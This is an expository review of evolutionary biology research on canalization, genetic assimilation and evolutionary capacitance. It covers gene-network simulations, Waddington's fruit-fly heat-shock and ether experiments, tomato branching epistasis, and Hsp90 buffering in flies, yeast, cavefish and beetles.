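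### Deleting genes and changing the environment

Bergman and Siegal (2003), in *Evolutionary capacitance as a general feature of complex gene networks*, used the model to test whether capacitors have to be special genes such as the one for Hsp90. They let 100 populations evolve for 400 generations under strong selection for the founder's pattern, after which nearly all individuals had the same phenotype. They then deleted each of the ten genes in turn from every individual. The intact population was more variable than the same population without the gene in only 4 of the 1,000 comparisons. Almost any gene could therefore act as a capacitor because it belonged to a network.

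Hermisson and Wagner's objection applies to this apparently strong evidence of buffering. Selection had sorted the variants only by their effects in intact networks, so the comparison cannot show that intact networks resist new mutations better.

A second test avoids that problem because it involves no genetic variation among individuals. Bergman and Siegal randomly disturbed the starting pattern of single networks and measured how much the final pattern varied. Among 500 networks that had not evolved, 434 varied less when intact than with a gene deleted. After evolution, 479 of 500 did. Evolution made this difference more common, but most networks showed it from the start. One likely reason is that the simulation accepted only founders whose networks settled into a stable pattern, but did not repeat this check after deleting a gene.

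Bergman and Siegal found a similar pattern in yeast. The activity of the remaining genes varied more across 53 strains that each lacked one gene than across 63 measurements of normal yeast. But in *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2008), Levy and Siegal measured cell shape across a comprehensive collection of deletion strains and found a loss of robustness for only about 5 percent of genes, which tended to interact with many others. A model network of ten densely connected genes is probably a poor guide to how many genes in a whole genome act as capacitors, although it may correctly show why some do.

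Bergman and Siegal also tested whether the released variation speeds adaptation. They moved 200 populations to a new optimum in which three of the ten genes had to switch state. Populations in which mutations could disable whole genes, and occasionally restore them, reached it in an average of 314 generations, and populations without such mutations took 391. When the optimum moved immediately after founding, before hidden variation could build up, the averages were 379 and 461, and the difference was just short of statistically significant. Bergman and Siegal suggested that the benefit might therefore depend on stored variation. But the gap was 82 generations without stored variation and 77 with it, so disabling genes may have helped for some other reason, perhaps by allowing larger steps.

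A deletion is a crude substitute for a new environment. Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013), in *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, instead simulated cells with networks of 20 genes that responded to outside signals. Populations of 100,000 adapted to two signals, accumulated mutations for another 20,000 generations, and then received a new one. To measure hidden variation, Iwasaki and colleagues divided the range of possible phenotypes into bins and counted how many more bins the population occupied under the new signal than under a familiar one.

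Stronger stabilizing selection reduced the visible share of genetic variation but did not deplete the hidden part. Hidden variation shrank when individuals met more environments during their lives, as expected if familiar conditions expose alleles to selection. Larger networks stored more hidden variation. The measure gives a grid cell with one individual the same weight as a cell with thousands, so a high score does not imply a high VA.

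### When robustness helps adaptation

Wagner argued that robustness reduces the number of new phenotypes within reach of a single genotype but increases the number within reach of all the genotypes that share a phenotype. When most mutations do nothing, each genotype gives selection fewer new phenotypes to choose from, but a population can spread through its genotype network and reach different ones. Among 75,000 RNA sequences, those with more neighbours of the same fold had fewer different folds within reach (a correlation of −0.64). Among 25,000 structures, the more robust ones had more new folds around their genotype networks (a correlation of 0.55).

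The positive correlation is partly a product of how Wagner estimated it. He could not survey whole genotype networks, so he multiplied the number of new folds found in a sample by the structure's frequency, and frequent structures are also robust. His simulations are better evidence. He started populations of 500 identical sequences with either a common, robust structure or a rare, fragile one, gave each sequence one mutation per generation, and removed every mutant whose fold changed. After ten generations, the populations with the robust structure had an average of 2,118 different folds one mutation away, compared with 874 for those with the fragile structure. Fewer mutants were removed from the robust populations, so they accumulated more diverse sequences. Across 4,000 structures, the correlation was also positive but modest, at 0.27.

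Having a greater variety of folds within reach did not make a distant target easier to find. When Wagner let single sequences wander by mutation towards an arbitrary structure, the robustness of the starting sequence made almost no difference to the length of the walk. A typical walk passed through about 60 other structures, and the properties of the first one soon stopped mattering. Common structures were somewhat easier to find than rare ones, wherever the walk began.

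Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when robustness speeds up adaptation and when it slows it down. In their model a fraction q of mutations is neutral, so q measures robustness. The other mutations produce one of the K phenotypes that the genotype can reach, out of P alternatives. A neutral mutation gives the genotype a new random set of K reachable phenotypes. The environment then changes so that one of the P alternatives becomes the best.

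Suppose K is 5 and P is 100. If q is 0, every mutation kills its carrier, the population keeps a single genotype, and there is a 95 percent chance that this genotype cannot reach the new optimum by one mutation. If q is 1, many genotypes in the population are one mutation away from the optimum, but that mutation never occurs. Adaptation is fastest at an intermediate value of q, and the best value rises as K becomes smaller relative to P. If K equals P, every genotype can already reach every phenotype, so neutral mutations don't help the population and robustness only slows adaptation.

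The benefit of robustness also depends on population size and mutation rate. When either was higher, the results came closer to the simple expectation that robustness slows adaptation, perhaps because even a fragile population then usually contains an individual within reach of the optimum. For RNA chains of 40 bases, Draghi and colleagues estimated that K is about 19 and P more than 60,000, well within the range where some robustness should help. Laboratory experiments with ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as enzymes, have since tested this idea.

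Many traits, however, are unlike RNA folds. For body length, almost any genotype can mutate to make the animal slightly longer or shorter. K is then effectively close to P, so robustness probably just reduces the supply of useful variation.

Espinosa-Soto and colleagues let populations of 200 gene networks evolve for 10,000 generations and then disturbed them. Unlike in the RNA models, populations with robust phenotypes did not produce a greater variety of new patterns after mutation. They did produce a greater variety after disturbances that did not change the genes, such as a different starting pattern or random errors during development. The second result is more relevant to organisms in new conditions, though it only measures how many patterns appear and not how many would be useful.

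### Boolean and noisy networks

Mathematicians use the word "canalizing" in a narrower sense than biologists. In a Boolean network, where every gene is on or off, a rule is canalizing if at least one input has a value that fixes the output regardless of the other inputs. For example, a gene might turn on if activator A is present, or if B and C are both present. When A is present, B and C make no difference. Only about 0.03 percent of the roughly 4.3 billion possible rules with five inputs are canalizing.

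Almost all the rules in expert-built models of real gene networks are canalizing, according to Kadelka's 2025 review *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, which draws on 122 such models. Networks with canalizing rules are also more stable than networks with the same wiring but random rules. Two copies of a canalizing network that start with one gene in different states are more likely to end in the same final pattern.

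The canalizing rules that provide this stability also tend to have lopsided outputs, mostly on or mostly off, so a network's possible final patterns resemble one another. Kadelka describes a trade-off in which the route to a final pattern is well protected, but the pattern itself lies close to the boundary with another. On Waddington's landscape, the valleys would be deep along the slope but separated by low ridges at the bottom. A mature cell might then be easier to push into another state than its reliable development would suggest.

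Canalizing rules are common in published models, but it is uncertain how far this reflects nature. Kadelka notes that some modellers assume such rules to fill gaps in their data, that models with interesting properties may be more likely to be published, and that almost all of the models describe a few laboratory species. Even if the rules are as common as they appear, the chemistry by which proteins switch genes on and off may produce them without any selection for robustness.

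Estrella Dzib and Holehouse (2026), in *How is gene-regulatory evolution affected by cell-to-cell variability?*, added random variation to Wagner's model by multiplying every weight in each new individual by a random positive number with an average of 1. Offspring inherited the original weights but not the multipliers. Networks that evolved with more of this noise also became better buffered against mutation.

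The two networks in the earlier example show why. With weights of 1 and 1, positive multipliers can never make the sum negative, so gene 1 always turns on. With weights of 2 and −1, gene 1 turns off whenever the second multiplier is more than twice the first. In this model, that happens in a third of individuals if the multipliers have a variance of 1. Selection under noise therefore favours the first network, which, unlike the second, also survives deletion of an input. Estrella Dzib and Holehouse measure this property with an alignment score, which is highest when every weight pushes its gene towards the target state. For gene 1, the score is 1 in the first network and one-third in the second. They borrowed the idea from Hopfield networks, artificial neural networks that recall stored patterns using essentially the same updating rule.

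An older model by Kunihiko Kaneko also linked robustness to noise with robustness to mutation. Amemiya and Sakata (2026) rebuilt it in *A Reexamination of Noise-Driven Robustness Evolution in Gene Regulatory Networks*, filling in computational details missing from the original publication. They reproduced its main qualitative findings, though some of the numbers differed. Populations that evolved under more noise also reached their usual final pattern from a wider range of starting patterns.

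A link between resistance to noise and resistance to mutation would help canalization theory, because selection for resistance to mutation is weak, whereas every individual experiences noise. But the link is not inevitable. In *Gene network robustness as a multivariate character*, Le Rouzic (2022) measured five kinds of robustness in simulated networks of six genes, including resistance to early and late disturbances and to inherited and acquired mutations. The five were substantially correlated, yet direct selection could change them to different degrees. In real yeast, deleting the gene HTZ1 increased sensitivity to small environmental differences but not to mutations.

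### Which results depend on the assumptions

In almost any model in which genes interact, many genotypes share a phenotype, and a disturbance can make their phenotypes differ. This holds regardless of whether genes are simply on or off or how many genes the network has. The claim that robustness evolves as a by-product is less secure because it depends on the rule that networks which fail to settle die. Siegal and Bergman counted a network that cycles among several patterns as a failure, but real cells rely on such cycles, for instance to control division. Le Rouzic also cites simulations by Odorico and colleagues (2018) in which selection favoured networks that held an equilibrium but did not have to reach it from a different starting state. Those networks became robust to mutation and more sensitive to their environment.

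According to *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, selection can raise robustness above the average for the genotype network only if the population acquires many new mutations in the network each generation. Siegal and Bergman's populations acquired about 50 per generation. If mutations altered a real ten-gene network in one birth per million, a population would need well over a million individuals to meet this condition. The simulated mutations are also unusually large, since each replaces a weight with an unrelated number, whereas many real mutations in regulatory DNA change a gene's activity only slightly.

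Finally, the models describe molecules or single cells. *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* observes that support for the idea that robustness aids evolvability has come from single-celled organisms, protein and RNA structures, and models of networks within one cell, while Waddington was writing about animal development. Animal tissues form through signals among many cells, which a model of one network settling into one pattern leaves out.

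## Experiments that disrupt normal development

A simulated population carries hidden variation because of how the modeler designed its genes. Biologists test whether living populations also carry it by disturbing development with heat, chemicals or mutations and checking whether the differences that appear are heritable.

### Heat shock and the missing wing vein

A fruit fly's wing has a short posterior crossvein that joins two of the long veins. Waddington started with a wild stock from Edinburgh in which no fly lacked this vein under normal conditions. He heated pupae to 40°C for four hours, between 17 and 23 hours after they had formed. Of the 2,213 flies that his assistant, Evelyn Paton, then classified, 747 (34 percent) had a gap in the vein or no vein. Geneticists call such flies phenocopies, because the environment has made them look like a known mutant.

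Waddington then set up two lines. In the upward line he bred only from flies with a damaged crossvein, and in the downward line only from flies with a normal one. He heated the pupae again in every generation.

| Generation | Crossveinless after heat shock, upward line | Crossveinless after heat shock, downward line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
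| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 14 | 79% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

Selection explains only part of the rise. Starting in generation 5, Waddington heated only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the age he had found most sensitive, and the frequency jumped in both lines. The gap between the lines is a better measure of selection's effect, and it grew from 7 percentage points in generation 3 to 83 in generation 23. Waddington could not explain why the downward line partly rebounded after generation 16.

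In each generation, Waddington also raised some pupae of the upward line without heat. The first few crossveinless flies appeared among them in generation 14, and by generation 16 they made up 1 to 2 percent of the unheated flies. Waddington bred from these crossveinless flies and obtained four lines in which 67 to 95 percent of flies were crossveinless at 25°C without heat shock. At 18°C, at least 99 percent were crossveinless.

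Waddington called this process genetic assimilation, in which a trait first induced by a stimulus is selected until it appears without the stimulus. Crosses with other stocks showed that the trait depended on many genes. Several regions of the X chromosome, not just the known *crossveinless* gene, together had a large effect, and other chromosomes also contributed.

### Ether and the second pair of wings

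Exposing a fly embryo to ether vapour can partly turn its halteres, the balancing organs behind the wings, into wings. Mutations called *bithorax* have the same effect. Waddington exposed embryos to ether and bred from the flies with the most winglike halteres. After about 20 generations, a few flies developed the trait without ether. Nanjundiah (2010) notes in *C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation* that the altered flies had also lost the ability to fly.

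The genetics were less tidy than in the crossvein experiment. Waddington (1957), in *The genetic basis of the ‘Assimilated Bithorax’ stock*, reported that genes on all the chromosomes contributed, together with a recessive factor on the X chromosome that acted through the mother. Females with two copies of this factor had some bithorax offspring even in an otherwise normal stock. Waddington thought the factor might have been present at a very low frequency from the start or arisen by mutation during the experiment.

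The maternal factor did not make offspring more likely to respond to ether, so there is no obvious way that selection among ether-treated flies would have favoured it. It may have spread only once Waddington began breeding from untreated flies that showed the trait.

### Why assimilation does not require acquired traits to be inherited

*Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes a threshold model that explains how selection could produce these results with ordinary genes. In the model, a fly loses its crossvein if its concentration of some factor exceeds a threshold. At first, no fly exceeds the threshold at normal temperatures, but heat shock lowers it enough that the flies with the highest concentrations become crossveinless. Breeding from those flies raises the average concentration, and eventually some descendants exceed even the normal threshold.

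Suppose the concentration follows a bell curve with an initial average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the threshold is 0.4 after heat shock and 4 otherwise, and that selection changes the average but not the spread.

| Average concentration | Crossveinless with heat shock | Crossveinless without heat shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 95% | 2% |
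| 5 | nearly 100% | 84% |

When its average reaches 2, the made-up population resembles Waddington's upward line in generation 16, when 85 percent of treated flies and 1 to 2 percent of untreated flies were crossveinless. From then on, a breeder can select directly among untreated flies.

The model doesn't require new mutations either, because selection can make a practically impossible combination of existing alleles common. Suppose ten genes affect the concentration, and each has an allele that raises it and starts at a frequency of 20 percent. About one fly in 100 trillion would have two copies of the raising allele at all ten genes. If selection increased every frequency to 80 percent, about one fly in 87 would.

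For acquired traits to be inherited, the heat would have to change what a fly passes on to its offspring. In the threshold model, the heat only reveals which flies already carry many raising alleles. Nanjundiah describes a version of the ether experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. Waddington exposed some members of each family to ether, then bred from the untreated siblings in the families that responded most strongly. The trait still became assimilated, although by this account no ancestor of the final flies had been exposed to ether.

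Waddington also tried to assimilate traits in inbred lines, whose members are nearly identical genetically, and failed. Noble, in *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*, cites this result as evidence that assimilation uses variation already present in the stock. But he argues that Waddington should count as a Lamarckian, because a trait that individuals acquired from their environment became hereditary in the population. The disagreement over this label is mostly about words, since Noble also thinks that selection brought existing alleles together.

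### Existing variants, new mutations and canalization

Waddington doubted that new mutations explained his crossveinless lines, because selection had separated the two lines early, many genes were involved, and each generation was so large that a new mutation would have had little time to become common. But a single pair of lines is weak evidence, since a rare event in one of them could have affected the result.

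Marzec, Pelletier and colleagues (2022), in *Reexamining Waddington*, repeated the crossvein experiment in many independent lineages. Genomic and genetic analyses showed that the response came largely from existing variants in many genes, not from new variants of large effect. However, *Genes to Genomes* describes a repeat of Waddington's heat-shock work in which Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues sequenced DNA and found that new mutations could also drive assimilation. Their flies had acquired small deletions and insertions of mobile DNA. Existing variation is probably the usual source, but this has to be checked for each line.

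Waddington believed that selection made the crossveinless trait more frequent and also canalized it, making its development more stable. The threshold model doesn't include this stabilization. Marzec and colleagues tested for it by varying the environment of their evolved lineages and by inducing new mutations in them, which avoids the bias that Hermisson and Wagner described. They found no evidence that canalization had changed. Assimilation can therefore happen without a change in canalization, and Waddington's most famous experiment supports his broader theory much less than he thought.

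### Locating the hidden variants

Selection experiments show that a stock contains hidden variants but don't identify the genes that carry them. In the 1990s geneticists repeated the ether experiment and tracked *Ultrabithorax*, a gene that normally keeps halteres from developing as wings. They exposed embryos to ether for ten minutes, about three hours after the eggs were laid, and bred from the affected adults. Over eight generations the share of affected flies rose from 13 percent to about 45 percent.

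One marker allele in *Ultrabithorax* rose from a frequency of 39 percent to between 85 and 89 percent in three such experiments. When the geneticists bred from resistant flies instead, it fell to 11 percent. Three markers elsewhere in the genome hardly changed. The marker probably lies near the variant responsible, which seems to be in DNA that controls the gene's activity. Ether also eliminated the gene's protein from patches of the tissue that forms the halteres, which suggests that ether may switch off some versions of the gene more easily than others. In untreated flies, both versions produce normal halteres.

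Researchers can also expose hidden variants with a mutation. The fly gene *Egfr* encodes a signal receptor that helps determine which cells in the eye become light detectors. When geneticists crossed an overactive form of *Egfr* into many wild lines, it roughened the eyes of some lines more than others. Part of this difference was associated with common variants in *Egfr* itself.

The nematode mutation described earlier affects the worm's version of the same receptor, and biologists can measure a difference inside the worm's cells that is not visible in its normal anatomy. Six cells in a row along the underside of a *C. elegans* larva can form the vulva. A nearby cell releases a signal. The closest of the six receives the most and forms the inner part of the vulva, its two neighbours form the sides, and the other three take no part. Duveau and Félix describe a fluorescent reporter of the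 signalling pathway that is about half as active in this central cell in strain N2 as in strain AB1. Both strains still use exactly three cells, because the number barely changes over a wide range of signal strengths.

The receptor mutation weakens the signal enough to move both strains out of that range. N2's weaker signalling may help explain why it loses more vulval cells than AB1. Genetically identical worms also begin to differ from one another. Duveau and Félix crossed the strains and measured 60 inbred lines from the cross. A region containing *nath-10* explained about 30 percent of the variation among the lines at 25.5°C, but they could not reliably detect its effect at 20°C. Exposing this variant therefore required a particular temperature as well as a mutation, and an experimenter who used only one temperature might have missed it.

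### Four tomato genes and sudden branching

A drastic mutation reveals that hidden variants exist, but little about how they affect one another. Zebell, Martí-Gómez and colleagues studied these interactions in *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* (2025) by combining mild and severe mutations in four tomato genes. They counted branches in the inflorescence, the stem system that bears the flowers. In normal plants it seldom branches. The genes form two pairs, *J2* with *EJ2* and *PLT3* with *PLT7*. Each is a pair of paralogues, genes descended from a single duplicated gene.

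Two wild relatives of the tomato have small deletions, of 8 and 10 DNA letters, in a region that controls the activity of *EJ2*. Cultivated tomatoes with either wild version rarely branch. If *J2* is also defective, plants with one version branch slightly more, and plants with the other average five branches per inflorescence. These plants also carried other wild DNA, so Zebell and colleagues used gene editing to make seven new alterations in the same control region. All seven caused branching, but only in plants without a working *J2*.

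The deletions disrupt sites where PLT proteins can bind. In tobacco leaves, the PLT3 protein strongly activated the normal control region of *EJ2* but not the damaged versions. Tomato plants lacking both *PLT* genes had very little *J2* or *EJ2* activity and showed extreme branching. The *PLT* genes therefore appear to switch on *J2* and *EJ2*.

Zebell and colleagues then crossed plants to produce 216 combinations of alleles, including many with one working and one defective copy of a gene. They scored 35,606 inflorescences over four field seasons in two environments. A model in which each mutation adds a fixed number of branches explained 46 percent of the deviance, a measure of unexplained variation in counts. This rose to 59 percent when mutations instead multiplied the number of branches, and to 83 percent when each pair of mutations could also interact in its own way.

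Within a gene pair, mutations acted synergistically, meaning that two together had a greater effect than the product of their separate effects, usually by a factor of three to nine. For example, if two mutations each triple the number of branches, multiplication predicts a ninefold increase, and sixfold synergy raises it to 54-fold. The paralogues probably buffer each other, so the plant loses most of the function only when both are impaired.

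This explains how small hidden changes can produce sudden branching. Suppose a normal plant averages 0.01 branches per inflorescence. Either mutation alone raises this to 0.03, which a grower would hardly notice. Together they raise it to 0.54, or more than one branch for every two inflorescences. If the two mutations were spreading separately in a population, a single cross could bring them together and produce the trait within a generation or two.

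Zebell and colleagues found antagonism between the two pairs, meaning that mutations in one pair weaken the effects of mutations in the other. Losing *PLT3* multiplied branching by 11.2 in an otherwise normal plant but by 6.2 in a plant without *J2*. Losing *PLT3* and one copy of *PLT7* multiplied it by 81 in an otherwise normal plant but by only 2.5 in a plant that lacked *J2* and had a badly damaged *EJ2* control region.

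One equation describes the whole pattern. Let x be the logarithm of the factor by which a plant's *J2* and *EJ2* mutations would multiply branching on their own, and y the same for its *PLT* mutations. The logarithm of their combined effect is

x + y − kxy

where k is a constant. If k were zero, the two effects would simply multiply. Because k is positive, the *PLT* mutations add only y(1 − kx), which means that their factor is raised to the power 1 − kx. From the figures above, this power is about 0.75 in plants without *J2* and about 0.21 in plants with both genes of that pair impaired. The model with this single constant explained 82 percent of the deviance, almost as much as the model that used 42 separate numbers for interactions between the pairs.

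The order in which the genes act may explain the antagonism. A plant with defective *PLT* genes hardly activates *J2* and *EJ2*, so damaging *J2* and *EJ2* as well has little further effect. Zebell and colleagues caution that a statistical model cannot establish the mechanism. They also describe the alleles as cryptic on their own, but plants that lacked only *PLT3* produced a few branches.

Gene editing allowed many combinations to be tested in nearly identical plants, but it also made the allele frequencies artificial. The study shows what hidden variants can do in combination, but not how often those combinations occur in wild populations. However, *J2* is missing from many related species, and in those species natural changes in *EJ2* could alter branching.

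### Interactions that rearrange with the environment

The tomato model has one fixed pattern of interactions, but a new environment can change the pattern. In *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, Zan and Carlborg (2020) reanalysed the growth of 4,390 yeast strains on 20 media, which differed in added chemicals or food source. All the strains descended from a cross between a laboratory strain and a vineyard strain, so each had a different mixture of the two parents' alleles.

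The analysis covered 130 loci that interacted with at least one other locus on at least one medium. Of the 212 interactions between pairs of these loci, 160 (75 percent) were detectable on only one medium. The effects of single loci also changed, differing significantly between media for 307 of the 311 loci that affected growth on their own.

The clearest example is a locus on chromosome VIII that interacted with seven other loci on a medium containing indoleacetic acid, a plant hormone. Variants at those seven loci affected growth in strains with one allele of the chromosome VIII locus but had little effect in strains with the other. The locus was therefore a capacitor, as biologists have also proposed for Hsp90. Zan and Carlborg found that the heritability of growth, meaning the share of variation due to VA, differed between the two groups of strains by 0.38 on the hormone medium and 0.13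 on a medium containing formamide. The difference was 0.06 on a medium containing the sugar raffinose, where the locus had lost all seven of its original interactions.

Total genetic variance in growth tended to be higher on those of the 20 media where more interactions were active. Zan and Carlborg conclude that changing interactions help to hide and release variation. The correlation is weaker evidence than its tiny P value suggests, because the analysis compares every pair of media and the pairs are not independent. Interactions are also easier to detect on media where genes account for more of the variation in growth. For the same reason, some of the 160 interactions that seemed specific to one medium may have existed on others but not reached statistical significance. The example on chromosome VIII is more convincing because it follows the same loci across media.

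If interactions do rearrange in this way, a variant's effect in a familiar environment may poorly predict its effect in a new one. But the study used a single cross, in which both parents' alleles are common at most loci, whereas many variants in natural populations are rare. It also did not sort the media by how familiar they would be to yeast in nature, so it cannot show that unfamiliar conditions release more variation than familiar ones.

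### Artificial shocks and natural populations

The experiments on flies, worms, tomatoes and yeast leave little doubt that normal-looking individuals can differ in heritable ways that a disturbance exposes. How these variants became common is much less certain. The case of *nath-10* showed that drift need not be the explanation. Marzec and colleagues found that the variants behind missing crossveins may also affect other traits and fitness in natural populations, in which case they are not entirely hidden from selection.

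A laboratory shock also differs from most natural stress in its regularity. Waddington heated every generation, at an age chosen to maximize the effect, and the first untreated crossveinless flies took 14 generations to appear. The upward line's response did not rise in the first three generations. A wild population that met such heat once in a thousand generations would undergo one round of selection, and the altered allele frequencies could then drift for a long time. If it met the heat often enough for assimilation, fewer of the variants would have stayed hidden. Assimilation therefore seems most plausible after a lasting move into conditions that were previously rare.

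Even then, the exposed trait would have to be useful. In the laboratory, Waddington made missing crossveins and extra wings advantageous by choosing which flies could breed. He saw no reason to think that losing a crossvein helps a fly survive heat, and flies with extra wings, which cannot fly, would presumably leave few descendants in the wild.

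## Experiments on Hsp90, a protein that buffers mutations

Heat and ether disturb many processes in a cell at once, so Waddington could not tell from his experiments what had kept the variation hidden. In 1998 Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist found that fruit flies with too little working Hsp90 developed many different heritable abnormalities, and they suggested that this protein normally hides the effects of the variants responsible. Researchers later found similar effects in plants, yeast, fish and beetles. Biologists still disagree about whether Hsp90 protects organisms from mutations in general and whether the traits it hides are ever useful.

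### How Hsp90 works and how stress could exhaust it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that has to fold into a particular shape to work. Chains that are still folding, or that heat has unfolded, tend to clump together irreversibly. Chaperones are proteins that prevent this by repeatedly binding to such chains and releasing them. *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution* (Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla, 2007) describes two jobs for the chaperone Hsp90. In ordinary conditions it works mainly on a set of "client" proteins, many of which relay the signals that guide development. It keeps an immature client ready until the right partner molecule arrives and stabilizes it. Under stress, Hsp90 also binds to almost any protein that has lost its shape.

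A chaperone works by binding other proteins, so a cell needs enough free chaperone molecules for the proteins that depend on them, called clients. Hsp90 is plentiful, at 1 to 2 percent of the cell's soluble protein. But when heat or poison damages many proteins, the damaged proteins occupy Hsp90 that the clients need. Cells respond by making a few times as much Hsp90, but this may not be enough under severe stress. In an interview with Gitschier, *A Flurry of Folding Problems*, Lindquist described Hsp90 as "excess folding capacity that gets used up with stress". She was speaking of yeast, which normally needs only a little of its Hsp90. Flies seem to have less to spare. Rutherford and colleagues report that losing one of the two copies of the gene seriously impairs many clients, although the flies usually survive and breed.

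A shortage of Hsp90 could expose hidden variants directly or indirectly. A client protein may carry a variant that makes it less stable, so that it folds properly only when Hsp90 is abundant. Or the client may be normal but relay a weaker signal when Hsp90 is scarce, so that variants elsewhere in the same pathway begin to matter. Rutherford and colleagues think that much of the buffering is indirect, and yeast experiments by Jakobson and colleagues support this view. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the variants Hsp90 buffered in those experiments lay outside the protein-coding parts of genes.

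The threshold model that explained Waddington's crossveinless flies applies here too. Rutherford and colleagues estimate that halving Hsp90 weakens the signal behind bristle number by more than two standard deviations. Suppose that signal strength follows a bell curve and that a fly loses a bristle if its signal is four standard deviations below the usual average. About 0.003 percent of flies would normally lose a bristle. If the average fell by two standard deviations, 2.3 percent would, roughly 700 times as many. But the same fall would make some flies that would otherwise have extra bristles look normal, because it would weaken signals that would have been too strong. Even in this simple model, a shortage of Hsp90 hides some variants and exposes others.

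### Flies, plants and yeast

Rutherford and Lindquist impaired Hsp90 in flies with mutations and with a drug. Abnormalities appeared in nearly every adult structure, and the kind depended on the strain: one strain might have deformed eyes and another deformed wings. To test whether such a trait could respond to selection, they started with one male with a deformed eye and a few normal female relatives. They bred from affected flies for several generations, then split the descendants into three lines selected for the deformity and three selected against it. By generation 15, 80 to 90 percent of flies in the lines selected for the deformity had deformed eyes, compared with almost none in the others.

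The Hsp90 mutation that had first exposed the trait soon disappeared from all six lines, apparently because it harmed its carriers. The deformity no longer needed an Hsp90 shortage to appear, so it had undergone genetic assimilation. *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90* later predicted that an Hsp90 mutation would make two bristle counts that hardly vary in normal flies up to 14 times as responsive to selection under some models. The predictions were calculated from measured variances rather than observed in a selection experiment.

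In 2002 Christine Queitsch and colleagues reported similar effects in the plant thale cress (*Arabidopsis*). Seedlings treated with low doses of an Hsp90 inhibitor developed unusual forms that depended on their genetic background. Some came from recombinant inbred lines, each of which carries a fixed mixture of two parents' genes. Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, point out that untreated plants of the same lines sometimes had the same forms, though less often and less severely. The inhibitor may therefore have made each line more prone to an abnormality it already produced by chance. This would be a loss of developmental stability, which need not involve silent variants.

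Experiments on yeast provided better evidence that the exposed traits can be useful. Jarosz and Lindquist (2010), in *Hsp90 and Environmental Stress Transform the Adaptive Value of Natural Genetic Variation*, inhibited Hsp90 in yeasts from many habitats. This changed growth substantially in some conditions, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Jarosz and Lindquist traced most of the changes to variants the yeasts already carried, and found that a common temperature stress had similar effects. Hung, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Hsp90-dependent gene expression is strain-specific and common among yeast strains*, examined gene activity instead of growth. They found that inhibiting Hsp90 affected the activity of many genes differently across five diverse strains.

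### Eye size in cavefish

The Mexican tetra, a small freshwater fish, has sighted populations in surface rivers and blind ones in caves. In 2013 Nicolas Rohner and colleagues asked whether Hsp90 could have hidden variation in eye size among the surface ancestors of the cavefish. They raised surface fish with radicicol, a drug that blocks Hsp90. According to Gizmodo's *How the cavefish lost its eyes*, some of the adults had larger or smaller eyes than any in normal populations. Rohner then bred the fish with the smallest eyes. National Geographic reported that their offspring also had smaller eyes than average, even though their Hsp90 was working normally.

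The team then tried a more natural stress. Cave water contains few dissolved salts, so it conducts electricity poorly, and such water can trigger cells' heat-shock response. The Whitehead Institute's *Rapid evolution of novel forms* reports that surface fish raised in it also varied more in eye size. This is one of the few cases in which biologists have matched a plausible natural stress with the trait that evolved where the stress occurs.

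Cavefish responded differently to radicicol. Their eye sockets became smaller but not much more variable in size, which would make sense if selection in the caves had already fixed the alleles for small eyes. But only a few fish may have colonized each cave, and drift in such a small population would also remove variation. The experiments make it plausible that hidden variants helped cavefish lose their eyes, but Rohner and colleagues did not identify the genes involved, so they could not check whether cavefish carry the alleles that the drug exposed in surface fish.

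### Small-eyed beetles

Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, linked an exposed trait to both a gene and a benefit. They impaired Hsp90 in two ways in red flour beetles from a stock collected in Croatia in 2010. One was RNA interference, in which injected double-stranded RNA makes cells destroy the messenger RNA copied from a matching gene. For the other, they mixed 17-DMAG, a drug that blocks the Hsp90 protein, into the larvae's flour.

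Sayed and colleagues injected male pupae and later mated them with untreated females. Many of the offspring had deformed legs, but this trait was not heritable. The team then made 15 pairs from offspring with deformed legs. Two pairs produced young with reduced eyes (25.5 and 29.4 percent of their offspring). Nobody had seen this trait in the stock before, and it appeared again when the team used the drug.

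| Treatment | Generation with reduced eyes | Beetles with reduced eyes |
|---|---|---|
| RNA interference in males | Grandchildren | 32 of 757 (4.2%) |
| Drug, low dose | Children | 1 of 226 (0.4%) |
| Drug, high dose, first experiment | Children | 39 of 764 (5.1%) |
| Drug, high dose, second experiment | Grandchildren | 12 of 1,905 (0.6%) |
| Drug, high dose, third experiment | Grandchildren | 7 of 712 (1.0%) |

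The reduced eyes of adults had 44 percent of the normal area and about a quarter of the normal number of facets. The trait persisted for generations without further treatment, and the beetles' Hsp90 gene was as active as usual. Two beetles with reduced eyes almost always had young with reduced eyes. When Sayed and colleagues crossed them with normal beetles, nearly all the offspring had normal eyes, and about a quarter of the next generation had reduced eyes, as expected for a recessive allele at one locus. Crosses between the injected and the drug-treated lines produced only beetles with reduced eyes, so the same locus was responsible in both.

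After 51 generations, Sayed and colleagues sequenced DNA from groups of 50 beetles with normal eyes and 50 with reduced eyes in each line. In both lines, the two groups differed sharply in a single region of the genome. Twelve genes lie in or near this region, and the team used RNA interference to suppress six of them. Suppressing *atonal*, a gene involved in forming light-sensing cells, produced the same reduced eyes in 41 to 74 percent of adults, depending on the experiment. *Atonal* was also less active than normal in the reduced-eye lines. Reducing Hsp90 gene activity by about half in ordinary larvae lowered *atonal* activity by about 70 percent.

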